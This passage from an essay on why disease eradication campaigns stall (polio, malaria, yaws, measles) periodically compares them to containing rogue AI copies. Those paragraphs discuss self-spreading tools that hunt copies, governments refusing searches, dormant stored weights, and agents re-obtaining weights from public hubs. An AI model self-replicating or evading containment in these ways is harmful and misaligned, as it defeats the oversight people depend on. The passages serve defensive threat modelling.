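3. Where many children are unvaccinated, the virus keeps passing from child to child and adapts further to spreading between people. It can also exchange genetic material with related gut viruses.
4. After about a year of this, it can spread and paralyse much as wild poliovirus does.

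Laboratories call a type 2 poliovirus vaccine-derived once the VP1 region of its genome differs from the vaccine strain by at least six letters, which corresponds to about eight months of spread. For types 1 and 3, the threshold is ten letters. The virus counts as circulating when there is also evidence that it is passing between people in the community.

The vaccine can also paralyse a child who has just received it, about once in 2.7 million doses, but an outbreak can start only where a large group of children is unprotected. The first outbreak that scientists recognised while it was happening began in 2000 in Haiti and the Dominican Republic, where vaccination had lapsed. Mass vaccination with the same oral vaccine ended it.

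### The 2016 withdrawal of type 2

By 2015 the type 2 part of the vaccine was hard to justify. Nobody had found wild type 2 virus since 1999, but the vaccine's type 2 strain caused more than 90 percent of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks. It also weakened children's immune response to the other two types. In April and May 2016, countries therefore replaced the three-type oral vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. They made this change, known as the switch, within two weeks of one another, because a country that kept using type 2 could have exported it to neighbours whose youngest children had no protection.

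Planners expected a few type 2 outbreaks at first and stockpiled a live type 2 vaccine to stop them. But cases rose from 2 in 2016 to more than 1,000 in 2020, partly because vaccine-derived type 2 virus was already spreading undetected in places such as Borno. Every child born after the switch also lacked intestinal immunity to type 2. Countries were supposed to give each child at least one dose of injected vaccine to protect against paralysis, but a worldwide shortage delayed this in some countries.

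The emergency vaccine ended outbreaks where teams reached nearly every child, but it started new chains of infection where they missed many children or where the vaccine virus spread into districts outside the campaign. Responding to each of these new outbreaks took more live type 2 vaccine, while the number of children without immunity kept growing.

In 2024 an independent review commissioned by the polio campaign called the switch an "unqualified failure". It estimated that type 2 outbreaks since 2016 had paralysed more than 3,300 children and cost over $1.8 billion to fight. The reviewers criticised the campaign for inadequate preparation and slow, poor-quality responses to outbreaks. Keeping the old vaccine might not have been safe, though, since its type 2 strain was already causing outbreaks before 2016.

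### The redesigned vaccine

The emergency vaccine's replacement is novel oral polio vaccine type 2 (nOPV2), a live vaccine. Scientists altered its genome to make it more stable, so the virus must mutate several times, instead of once, to lose the main feature that weakens it. TV360 Nigeria reports that health workers have given more than two billion doses since WHO listed the vaccine for emergency use in 2020.

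Early estimates suggest that a dose of nOPV2, the newer type 2 vaccine, is about 80 percent less likely to start an outbreak than a dose of the old one. At that rate, two billion doses would still start as many outbreaks as 400 million doses of the old vaccine. In 2023 the campaign confirmed the first outbreaks from nOPV2, in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

WHO's table gives these counts of paralytic cases from circulating vaccine-derived viruses:

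| Type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 134 | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| Type 2 | 396 | 448 | 228 | 80 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 9 |

Type 2 cases halved in 2025, but the figures for 2026 do not show another fall of that size. By August 2026, WHO had recorded 112 vaccine-derived cases of all types, almost the same as the 111 recorded by the same week of 2025. Type 2 cases had fallen somewhat and type 1 cases had risen. *Polio This Week* (2026), a bulletin from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, lists 20 type 1 cases in South Sudan alone by 25 November. nOPV2 cannot prevent these cases because it protects only against type 2.

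Supply of nOPV2 is no longer the main difficulty. According to GPEI's *Polio News* (2026), a newly approved Indian manufacturer, Biological E, is expected to make 600 million doses a year. GPEI's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026) instead describes a shortage of resources and poorly run campaigns. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo had 58 of the 80 type 2 cases in WHO's August table. Ake's *World Polio Day* (2026) reported in October that the additional vaccination rounds Congo needed had no funding.

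Ending one outbreak doesn't prevent another. Ake reports that independent assessors confirmed in 2026 that type 2 outbreaks had ended in five African countries, including Uganda. On 3 November, workers in Kampala, Uganda's capital, collected two sewage samples that contained vaccine-derived type 2 virus.

A self-spreading tool for removing rogue AI copies could likewise become a problem of its own. The research institute RAND has discussed self-spreading software as a countermeasure. Such a program could move between machines, delete copies and fix the flaws that let them in. Like the oral vaccine, it would reach places that its operators could not. In 2003, the Welchia worm removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch, but its own traffic overloaded networks. Unlike a vaccine virus, ordinary software doesn't mutate when it copies itself, and its developers can give it an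 expiry date. An AI agent that hunted other agents would be riskier, because it would itself be a rogue AI copy if its operators lost control of it.

### The Kano boycott

Wild poliovirus remains in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which have both had districts where war, official restrictions or refusal kept vaccinators from reaching enough children year after year. Difficult living conditions don't explain why the virus is still there, because it has been eliminated from much poorer and more crowded places. India had its last case of wild polio in January 2011, although some experts had considered it the hardest country to clear because of its dense population and bad sanitation.

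Nigeria had the same difficulty earlier, in 2003, when political and religious leaders in several northern states stopped polio vaccination. Kano state's boycott lasted about eleven months. The leaders falsely claimed that the vaccine contained substances that made girls infertile or spread HIV. Some tests in Nigeria did find traces of a female sex hormone, but at levels far too low to affect fertility.

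People in Kano had reasons to be suspicious, though. In 1996 the American company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on 200 children there during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven died, and families said nobody had told them about the experiment. Pfizer denied that its drug had caused the deaths and said parents had agreed, but the families' lawsuit was still in progress when the boycott began. Many parents also wondered why strangers kept coming to the door with free drops against a disease they rarely saw, when the local clinic had no medicine for malaria or measles. Relations between the Muslim north and the federal government were poor, and the American-led invasion of Iraq had made people more suspicious of Western motives.

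Kano's government resumed vaccination in July 2004 after approving vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Scientific reassurance alone had not settled the dispute. The boycott allowed polio to spread. Nigeria's wild polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 782 in 2004, and virus from the north of the country reached about 20 countries that had been free of polio, including Indonesia.

### A false vaccination campaign, and the attacks in Pakistan

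In Pakistan, some of the suspicion was justified. In 2011 the CIA paid a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad so that it could obtain DNA from children in the house where it believed Osama bin Laden was living. To make the campaign look real, his team first vaccinated children in a poor neighbourhood, but according to The Guardian it moved on without returning to give them their second dose. The campaign did not involve polio, but polio workers were the vaccinators most Pakistanis knew, and militants could now cite a real case of espionage.

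The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later compared children born before and after the story became public. Vaccination rates fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support, which suggests that the news and the militants' use of it changed parents' behaviour. In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes for its operations.

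Armed groups had other grievances. In June 2012 a commander in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination until the United States stopped its drone strikes there. That December gunmen killed nine polio workers within a few days. Pakistani officials say that more than 200 vaccinators and police guards have died in such attacks since the 1990s.

The attacks continue. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) reports that gunmen killed two police guards in Balochistan in September and two more in Mohmand district on 3 November. They also kidnapped four polio workers in Tank on 2 November and a team supervisor in Jamrud two days later. Attacks can close an area for longer than one campaign, because every team then needs police, and armed guards make it harder to persuade families that the vaccine is harmless.

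Most parents in Pakistan accept the vaccine. The November campaign sent more than 200,000 workers door to door and reached 19.6 million children in the first three days, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). Some parents refuse because they believe the rumours about infertility, but some villages have turned teams away to press the government for electricity, roads or an end to military operations. Memish and Ahmed (2026), in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, acknowledge that repeated polio campaigns frustrate families who lack other basic services. Both were members of a GPEI delegation that visited the two countries in July.

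Parents' refusal can also make vaccination records inaccurate. Vaccinators mark a child's finger with ink after giving the drops, but some have marked children without vaccinating them, to avoid arguing with the parents. These false marks can make an area seem well protected when it is not.

### The end of house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan

During the war, the Taliban restricted house-to-house vaccination because they suspected vaccinators of gathering intelligence for air strikes and raids. In 2018 they banned it in the areas they controlled. Access improved after they took over the government in 2021. In June 2024 vaccinators went from house to house in most of Afghanistan for the first time in five years, though not in Kandahar, the southern province where the Taliban's leader is based.

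In October 2024 the authorities ended house-to-house vaccination throughout the country without a public explanation. Campaigns continue, but families now have to take their children to a mosque, clinic or other meeting point. Teams at these sites see only the children someone brings, and can't ask at the door about every child in the home, including a sleeping newborn. Restrictions on women's movement and work make this worse, since mothers may need a male relative to accompany them.

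Distance is also an obstacle to vaccination. Memish and Ahmed describe a father who travelled for an hour to have his four-year-old son vaccinated at a hospital in Kandahar, and they point out that such a journey can take up time a parent would otherwise spend earning a living. They write that coverage is still below the level needed for eradication and that visiting every home is the quickest way to raise it.

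A worldwide search for rogue AI copies would also need access to homes and offices, or at least to their computers, and some governments would probably refuse. As with polio, they might have good reasons. Software that can inspect every disk for model weights can also read everything else on it, so a government would have to trust foreigners not to use the search for espionage. The CIA's vaccination campaign in Abbottabad is a precedent for such misuse. Refusal would also be harder to work around than it is with polio. A country can protect its own children by vaccinating them, even if its neighbour doesn't, but a copy in a country that refuses searches could attack machines elsewhere over the internet. Other countries could block that traffic and secure their own machines, but they would have to keep doing so indefinitely. One possible compromise, similar to Kano's choice of an Indonesian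 supplier, is for each country to search with tools it trusts and for outside inspectors to check the results.

### The rise in wild cases in 2026

When WHO's emergency committee on polio met on 14 May 2026, Afghanistan and Pakistan had recorded only four wild cases with onset that year, and sewage detections were falling. The committee was judging progress against the goals of interrupting wild transmission in 2026 and stopping vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks by 2028 (WHO, *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). It unanimously decided that polio's international spread was still a public health emergency, as it had been since 2014. Its caution was justified, because by the time the decision became public on 25 August, Afghanistan had 19 cases (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026).

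Afghanistan's count then rose to 32 by 23 September (Xinhua, *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32*, 2026) and to 42 by 23 October (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan's trend was different, with 12 cases by 4 December (Arab News, *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive*, 2026). Together the two countries had at least 54 cases, already more than in all of 2025.

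WHO's August update reported the positive samples in this table. Most are sewage samples, but some are from patients' contacts and healthy children.

| Country | Wild cases, 2024 | Wild cases, 2025 | Wild cases, 2026 | Positive samples, 2024 | Positive samples, 2025 | Positive samples, 2026 to 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 (by 23 October) | 124 | 94 | 59 |
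| Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 12 (by 4 December) | 648 | 663 | 121 |

The combined total of positive sewage samples from Pakistan and Afghanistan fell in 2026, but it was misleading because Pakistan contributed most of the samples and its detections fell steeply. Afghanistan's 59 detections in little more than seven months were close to its 2025 rate, so they gave no sign that transmission there was declining.

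Case counts also lag behind the spread of the virus. The six children who brought the Afghan total to 42 fell ill between 25 August and 9 September (Herriman, 2026, *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week*), so October's figure was about six weeks out of date. Three of the six were from Kandahar, but one was from Kabul province, and earlier cases had occurred in Herat in the west and Baghlan in the north. The virus was therefore no longer confined to the south and east.

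Afghan authorities attribute the increase to the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan. Returning families could have brought the virus, and children who move between countries easily miss vaccination. But transmission in Pakistan was falling over the same period, so imported virus is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The virus could spread widely only where many children were already unprotected, as was probably the case without house-to-house visits. In late September the authorities held a four-day campaign for 12.7 million children, too late to affect the cases known by October.

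In Pakistan, 10 of the 12 cases were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the north-western border. Four were in Bannu district, where security restrictions have kept teams away from some children. Pakistan's polio programme says transmission there is still intense, despite the national decline. Low national counts have been misleading before. Pakistan and Afghanistan together recorded 5 wild cases in 2021, but 99 in 2024.

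Transmission was continuing in both countries in the autumn, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its 2026 goal. In October 2025 it was still aiming for certification by 2027, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). If the last wild infection occurred at the end of 2027, a three-year wait would put certification at the end of 2030.

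## Malaria and yaws: return after campaigns slackened

Cases of malaria and yaws fell close to zero in many places, and both diseases returned after governments and donors cut back the campaigns. Each campaign had a cheap, effective tool but lost much of its support once the disease was rare.

### The malaria programme of 1955 to 1969

The Global Malaria Eradication Programme relied on DDT, an insecticide that teams sprayed on the inside walls of houses. Many of the mosquitoes that spread malaria rest on a wall after biting. Earlier insecticides needed spraying every week, but DDT lasted six months to a year, so teams could cover large rural areas.

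The parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for ten days or more before it can infect anyone, so shortening mosquitoes' lives greatly reduces transmission. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, 35 percent live for ten days. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70 percent, fewer than 3 percent do. By contrast, halving the number of mosquitoes only halves transmission. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how a 1950s mathematical model of this effect strengthened the case for eradication.

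The planners did not expect to eliminate the mosquitoes. They expected that if transmission stopped for a few years, the parasites in people would die out, and spraying could end because returning mosquitoes would have nothing to pick up. They also wanted to finish quickly, since mosquitoes in Greece were already becoming resistant to DDT. WHO's experts therefore set out four phases, which Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, summarise:

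1. **Preparation.** The country sets up a national malaria service.
2. **Attack.** Teams spray every house in the malarious areas, aiming to stop transmission by the fourth year.
3. **Consolidation.** Spraying stops, and staff test people's blood to find and treat the remaining cases.
4. **Maintenance.** After three years without a local case, the ordinary health service takes over and watches for imported ones.

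Nájera and colleagues point out that the move from attack to consolidation was risky because nobody clearly knew how to find the last cases. The experts advised countries to judge by their own capacity, but campaign managers wanted numbers, so the experts set a threshold of 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people and later lowered it to 0.1. In a country of 10 million, the first threshold would allow spraying to stop with up to 5,000 cases a year.

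*The Global Health System* credits the programme with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich. The programme left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start because nobody knew how to stop transmission there. Nájera and colleagues add that most of the gains came in areas that already had good control programmes.

Elsewhere the programme was too rigid. It abandoned older methods such as draining marshes, discouraged local changes to the plan and treated further research as unnecessary. Resistance to DDT and to chloroquine, the main malaria drug, made the remaining work harder and more expensive. Money was also short because the United States, which had provided more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963.

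By 1967 more and more areas were returning from the consolidation phase to the attack phase. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future and should aim for control instead. It kept eradication as the ultimate goal, but from 1975 to 1994 foreign aid for malaria control averaged less than $20 million a year.

### Sri Lanka's return from 17 cases

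Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was the programme's model country. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* reports that malaria cases there fell from a typical two million a year in the late 1940s to 17 in 1963. Eleven of the 17 people had caught the disease abroad.

In April 1963 the government stopped spraying except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months, and the number kept rising even after teams resumed spraying in the affected places. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports 150 cases for 1964 and 538,000 for 1969, an average fivefold increase each year.

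Nájera and colleagues write that Sri Lanka's surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration and took no account of decades of evidence that the island had periodic epidemics. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* traces the epidemic to an outbreak in just two places in 1967. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* reports that the authorities had disbanded many of the spraying teams by that year.

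Malaria's return probably had other causes besides the end of spraying. People were moving around the country for mining and farm work, and the weather may have helped the mosquitoes. Karunaweera and colleagues consider the exact reason unclear, since few records survive and nobody kept samples of the parasites or mosquitoes. Resistance to DDT is a less likely trigger, because staff first detected it on the island in 1969, after cases had been rising for years.

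Renewed control reduced the number of cases, but Sri Lanka had 400,700 in 1975 and 680,000 in 1987. Its first year without local malaria was 2013, half a century after cases had fallen to 17, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016.

### A review of 75 resurgences

Cohen and colleagues looked for other cases like Sri Lanka's. They screened 927 records and found 208 reports of 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. They counted a resurgence when malaria increased over more than one year or season in a place where control measures had previously reduced it. Two reviewers then sorted every suggested cause and noted whether it was supported by a detailed analysis or only asserted.

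| Suggested cause | Resurgences (of 75) | Claims backed by detailed analysis (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 | 27 |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration, new farmland or warmer weather | 44 | 15 |
| Drug or insecticide resistance | 24 | 3 |

Most resurgences had several suggested causes, so the middle column adds up to more than 75. Lack of money was the most common reason programmes weakened, and it contributed to about half of the resurgences. In India, for example, American donations of DDT helped reduce malaria to about 100,000 cases in 1965. When the donations ended, India could not obtain enough insecticide, and cases reached 6 million by 1976.

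The evidence for these totals is thin, since only 45 of the 273 suggested causes rested on a detailed analysis. Cohen and colleagues also collected only resurgences, so their review cannot establish how often a programme weakened without malaria returning. Observers who see malaria return after spraying stops will also naturally blame the end of spraying, even if something else changed at the same time.

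Places where spraying ended for reasons unrelated to malaria trends provide better evidence. In Garki, Nigeria, a pilot project reduced the share of people infected to below 5 percent, but the share returned to about 50 percent after the project ended. Zanzibar's leader suspended a successful programme because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". The share of people infected there had fallen from 76 percent to under 5 percent, but by 1973 it was 54 percent on the main island. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports that malaria in Uganda returned quickly after house spraying stopped and fell when spraying resumed. These cases make it hard to doubt that stopping control can bring malaria back.

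However, countries that eliminated malaria have mostly stayed free of it. Cohen and colleagues cite a list of 50 successful programmes, only four of which appear among the resurgences. *A sticky situation* (2013) calls this stability "unexpected". It is probably partly because the countries that succeeded tended to have less malaria to begin with and better health services. But Taiwan, which had conditions well suited to malaria and depended on foreign money, also stayed free of it.

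### Relapses from the liver

Malaria caused by *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the two most common malaria parasites in people, would not end immediately even if all mosquito bites stopped. After an infected bite, the parasites travel to the liver. Most multiply there and then enter the blood, where they cause fever and can infect the next mosquito that bites. But some stay inactive in liver cells as hypnozoites. Weeks, months or even years later, these can become active and enter the blood, making the person ill and infectious again without a new bite.

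Ordinary malaria drugs kill only the parasites in the blood, so a patient can recover, test negative and still carry hypnozoites, which no routine test finds. When Breman and colleagues wrote in 2011, primaquine was the only drug that killed hypnozoites. Patients usually have to take it for 14 days, long after they feel well. Tafenoquine, a newer alternative, needs only one dose. Both drugs can destroy red blood cells in people with an inherited enzyme deficiency, so health workers should test for the deficiency first.

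This makes the threshold for ending the attack phase less reassuring, because it was based on infections in the blood and could not include those in the liver. In 2016, for example, Guatemala stopped local transmission of *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, which has no dormant liver stage. But the country still recorded 1,102 malaria cases in the first 40 weeks of 2026, according to Infobae's *Guatemala fortalece su hoja de ruta para acelerar la eliminación* (2026). That is about half the number in the same period of 2025. Health officials blame the remaining transmission on poor access to treatment, farm workers who travel for jobs, and patients who treat themselves with drugs that do not clear the liver.

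### Yaws after the mass campaigns

Yaws spreads through skin contact, mostly among children in poor tropical villages. It causes ulcers and can eventually deform the bones, but a single injection of long-acting penicillin cures it. From 1952 to 1964, WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a campaign in 46 countries and treated about 50 million people. Cases fell by about 95 percent, to an estimated 2.5 million.

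The campaign then handed the remaining work to local health services. Many could not reach the remote villages where yaws persisted, and they also had to deal with more common diseases. By the late 1970s yaws had returned in several countries, particularly in West Africa.

Yaws also has a latent stage, in which people have no ulcers but can develop them again years later. Latent infections usually outnumber visible ones several times over, so a health service that treats only people with visible symptoms will leave most infections untreated.

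Mass treatment became easier in 2012, when the physician Oriol Mitjà and his colleagues found that one oral dose of the antibiotic azithromycin worked as well as the injection. The next year they offered it to all of the roughly 16,000 people on Lihir Island in Papua New Guinea, and 84 percent took it. Teams returned every six months to treat any new patients and their contacts. The share of people with active yaws fell from 1.8 percent to 0.1 percent after 18 months, but rose again to 0.4 percent by 42 months.

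At every follow-up, more than 70 percent of the cases were in people who had missed the mass treatment or come from elsewhere. This suggests that latent infections among the 16 percent who went untreated were an important source of the rebound, although newcomers also brought infections in. Near the end, the teams found five cases resistant to the drug.

A later trial in the same province compared one round of mass treatment with three. After 18 months, active yaws had fallen to 0.16 percent of people with one round and 0.04 percent with three. So repeated rounds reach more of the people the first one missed, though some active cases remained after three.

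India did eliminate yaws. It recorded its last case in 2003 and spent years afterwards searching for more, and WHO certified the country free of the disease in 2016.

### Who pays for the last cases

A search costs roughly the same whether it finds a thousand cases or one, so the cost per case rises as a disease disappears. During its malaria eradication programme, Sri Lanka tested the blood of more than 5 percent of its population each year. If that share refers to the whole island's population of over 10 million, Sri Lanka ran at least 30,000 tests for each of the 17 cases in 1963. The Guinea worm campaign investigated more than 1,400 reports for every infected person or animal it found in 2025.

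Continuing malaria control when few cases remain prevents epidemics, but nobody can see or count the epidemics prevented. The work therefore looks like a poor use of money when judged by cases found. Cohen and colleagues call this the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. In Thailand, foreign aid for malaria control ended in 1970, after the share of positive blood tests had fallen to 1.7 percent. Within six years, the share had risen to 8 percent. In Swaziland (now Eswatini), the government cut the malaria staff from 36 to seven because the disease no longer seemed a problem, and epidemics followed.

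Officials who make such cuts aren't necessarily careless. Karunaweera and colleagues note that Sri Lanka's malaria programme had to compete for money with programmes for diseases such as dengue, which was making far more people ill. Cohen and colleagues recommend funding malaria work like childhood vaccination, as a permanent service whose budget does not depend on the previous year's case count.

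A search for rogue AI copies would likewise be hard to fund after several years of finding nothing. Officials could conclude that no copies remained or that the search did not work, and either would be a reason to stop paying. Companies would still monitor their networks for ordinary intruders, which might catch running copies, but they would have no everyday reason to look for dormant ones. One solution would be to legally require data centres and model hubs to search permanently, and to fund this from their normal fees. Waiting for a new outbreak before restoring the money would be riskier than with malaria. Sri Lanka had several years of warning, whereas copies in Palisade's simulation, which assumes unlimited targets, doubled in less than an hour. India's long search for yaws shows that a government can keep looking after the last case. However, latent yaws cannot outlive its carrier,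 while a stored copy has no such limit, so it would be unclear when to stop searching.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Malaria programmes are losing funding while the disease is still common. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 9 million more cases than in 2023. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half of the $9.3 billion that WHO's strategy called for by 2025. International aid fell by 21 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025).

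Malaria was increasing when donors made these cuts, so the paradox of success cannot explain them. Donors reduced aid for many purposes at once. The Global Fund, one of the largest funders of malaria work, describes "abrupt and far-reaching cuts" in its *Results Report 2026* (2026) that also affected programmes against AIDS and tuberculosis.

WHO reports that countries cancelled or postponed most of their planned malaria surveys but kept most campaigns to distribute mosquito nets and preventive drugs on schedule. Protecting those campaigns first is understandable because they prevent illness directly, but with fewer surveys, governments will be slower to notice where malaria is returning. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reports that malaria cases in the region have risen over the past two years, with several countries losing earlier gains.

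The African Leaders Malaria Alliance, a group of heads of state, projects that a 30 percent cut in funding could cause 146 million additional cases and 397,000 additional deaths by 2030, according to Zawya's *Declining funding undermines Africa’s vision to eliminate malaria*. The projection depends on a model and comes from a group that is asking donors for more money, but malaria also increased after earlier cuts.

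## Measles: elimination lost through imported cases

Malaria mostly returned where governments had cut back control efforts, but measles can return while a country's vaccination programme is still running. Infected travellers keep bringing the virus in, and a small fall in vaccination is enough to let it spread. On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

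### How susceptible people accumulate

CNN's *US loses its measles elimination status after 26 years* (2026) reports that the United States still had outbreaks every year after it eliminated measles in 2000. Infected travellers started these outbreaks, which usually stayed small because most people around the patients were immune.

Before the vaccine, nearly every child caught measles and became immune for life. Once the virus is gone, children who miss the vaccine stay susceptible, and each year's births add more of them. If 8 percent of children go unvaccinated each year, after ten years the number without protection equals 80 percent of one year's births. Many of them are still susceptible as adults. In the European Union and its close neighbours, 51 percent of the 2,339 people who caught measles in the year to July 2026 were 15 or older, according to the *Measles and Rubella monthly report*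 (2026) from ECDC, the EU's disease control agency.

Small drops in vaccination coverage matter because they can greatly increase the proportion of people left unvaccinated. *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (The Rio Times, 2026) cites figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that measles vaccination among US kindergartners fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.4 percent in 2025–26. The unvaccinated share rose from 4.8 to 7.6 percent, an increase of more than half. *Canada loses its measles-free status amid outbreak. How close is the US?* (The Independent, 2025) reports that the share of Canadian two-year-olds with at least one dose fell from about 90 percent in 2019 to 82 percent in 2022 and 2023, which nearly doubled the share with no dose.

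Border checks cannot reliably keep measles out. PAHO (2025) describes an unvaccinated five-year-old girl who arrived in Mexico on 29 January 2025 after travelling through Thailand, Laos, Vietnam, Japan and the United States. Her rash appeared 12 days later, so she probably looked healthy when she landed. People with measles become infectious about four days before the rash, and the virus can stay in the air of a room for up to two hours after they leave.

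A country that cleared rogue AI copies from its own data centres would likewise still be exposed to copies running abroad. Data crosses borders more easily than travellers do. Sending 140 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes. Blocking large transfers at the border might not help, since an agent could download the weights from a public hub, as ordinary developers do. The cleared machines would also still have their old security flaws, and each new unsecured machine would add to the number at risk, much as unvaccinated births do for measles. Investigators could not easily tell whether a new copy had come from abroad or survived at home, because exact copies of a file have no mutations to compare.

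### The 12-month rule

A country loses its elimination status when a single chain of measles infections lasts 12 months or more within its borders. The rule distinguishes countries where the virus keeps spreading from those that only receive it repeatedly from abroad. A country could have six imported outbreaks of two months each and keep its status, but it would lose that status if one small chain lasted a year.

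To apply the rule, a commission of experts has to decide which cases belong to the same chain. Laboratories first sequence 450 letters of the virus's genetic code to identify its genotype. Nearly all recent measles viruses belong to two genotypes, B3 and D8, so laboratories also sort them into lineages with the same or nearly the same sequence. For example, PAHO's *Epidemiological Update* (2021) identifies the virus then circulating in Brazil as D8, lineage Gir Somnath.IND/42.16. The lineage is named after a virus from the Indian district of Gir Somnath in week 42 of 2016.

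Virus lineages can show that measles entered a country several times. PAHO (2025) reports that in Argentina in 2025, laboratories found a lineage named after Ontario in some imported cases and one named after Quetta, Pakistan, in two cases from England. Investigators traced another 24 cases to people who had arrived from Russia.

A shared lineage does not prove that cases form one chain, because two travellers could bring the same virus from the same foreign outbreak months apart. Investigators also interview patients about their contacts and compare the virus's whole genome from each case. The Irish Times' *US loses measles elimination status amid worst outbreak in 26 years* (2026) reports that the commission would have considered both kinds of evidence for the United States.

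PAHO dated the American chain from 20 January 2025, when an outbreak began in West Texas. This date matters only if the Texas outbreak was connected to later ones elsewhere. But Utah's public health laboratory found that one strain had circulated in that state alone for more than a year and caused over 95 percent of its cases. The strain caused more than 600 infections between June 2025 and June 2026. The virologist Angela Rasmussen told CNN that the Utah data would have been enough to decide whether the country had lost its elimination status. HealthDay's *After 26 Years, U.S. Loses Its Measles Elimination Status, Report Says* (2026) cites public data showing at least two American chains that lasted more than a year.

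### The Americas, 2016 to 2025

In 2016 the Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate measles. The region keeps that status only while every country in it does, so it lost the status in 2018, when a chain of transmission in Venezuela passed 12 months. People leaving Venezuela, where health services were collapsing, carried measles into northern Brazil, which lost its own status in 2019. Brazil had its last case from sustained local transmission in June 2022, and the region regained its status in November 2024.

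The next long chain of transmission began in October 2024, when a traveller brought measles to Canada, according to CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status*. The outbreak spread to ten provinces and territories, and about 90 percent of the patients were unvaccinated. In November 2025 PAHO found that the chain had lasted more than 12 months, so Canada lost the elimination status it had held since 1998, and the Americas lost theirs again.

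The virus also moved back and forth between countries. Noel Brewer, who chairs the committee that reviews the American evidence, told The Irish Times that the United States had exported outbreaks to Canada and Mexico and received cases back from them. But Canada's outbreak began three months before the one in Texas, so an American export cannot have started it. La Raza's *El sarampión ya no se considera eliminado en EEUU, México y Bolivia* (2026) reports that the North American outbreaks began in Mennonite communities. Mennonites are a Protestant group with close family ties across Canada, the United States and Mexico, which gave the virus a route between places where many people were unvaccinated.

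### Where countries stood in late 2026

The 2025 counts in this table come from PAHO (2026), except the American one, which comes from La Nación's *EEUU, Bolivia y México pierden estatus de países libres de sarampión* (2026). The August counts come from a later PAHO situation report (2026). Bolivia's latest count comes from La Nación, and the latest American count comes from The Rio Times.

| Country | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2026 | Elimination status |
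|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,289 | 5,412 (by 12 November) | Lost in November 2026 |
| Mexico | 6,428 | 12,479 (by 8 August) | Lost in November 2026 |
| Bolivia | 597 | 108 (by mid-November) | Lost in November 2026 |
| Canada | 5,436 | 1,114 (by 8 August) | Lost in November 2025 |
| Guatemala | 1 | 31,140 (by 8 August) | Not yet lost |

Elimination status is a poor guide to how much measles a country has. Bolivia lost its status with 108 cases in 2026, while Guatemala, with far more cases than any other country in the region, kept its status because its chain of transmission had not yet lasted 12 months. HeadTopics' *US, Mexico, and Bolivia Lose Measles-Free Status Amid Outbreaks* (2026) puts the 12-month mark for Guatemala at 23 December. Guatemala also shows how quickly an outbreak can grow after years of apparent safety. It had a single case in 2025, 6,209 by the twentieth week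 of 2026, according to PAHO (2026), and five times as many by early August.

The official decisions also come late. The United States and Mexico passed 12 months of transmission in January and February 2026, but PAHO announced in its *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026) that the commission would review their status at its regular meeting in November. By then Mexico's outbreak had shrunk and the American one was growing. Mexico had recorded more than 1,314 cases in one week in February, but had 14 active cases when it lost its status. Its government says it has given 40.9 million doses and that coverage has reached 90 percent, according to CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026). American cases more than doubled between August and November, to the highest annual total since 1991. State authorities had reported ten deaths in 2026,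 while the CDC had confirmed six.

To regain elimination status, each country must submit a plan and then go 12 months without sustained transmission. Canada declared its outbreak over on 19 October 2026, so it will probably have to wait until at least autumn 2027.

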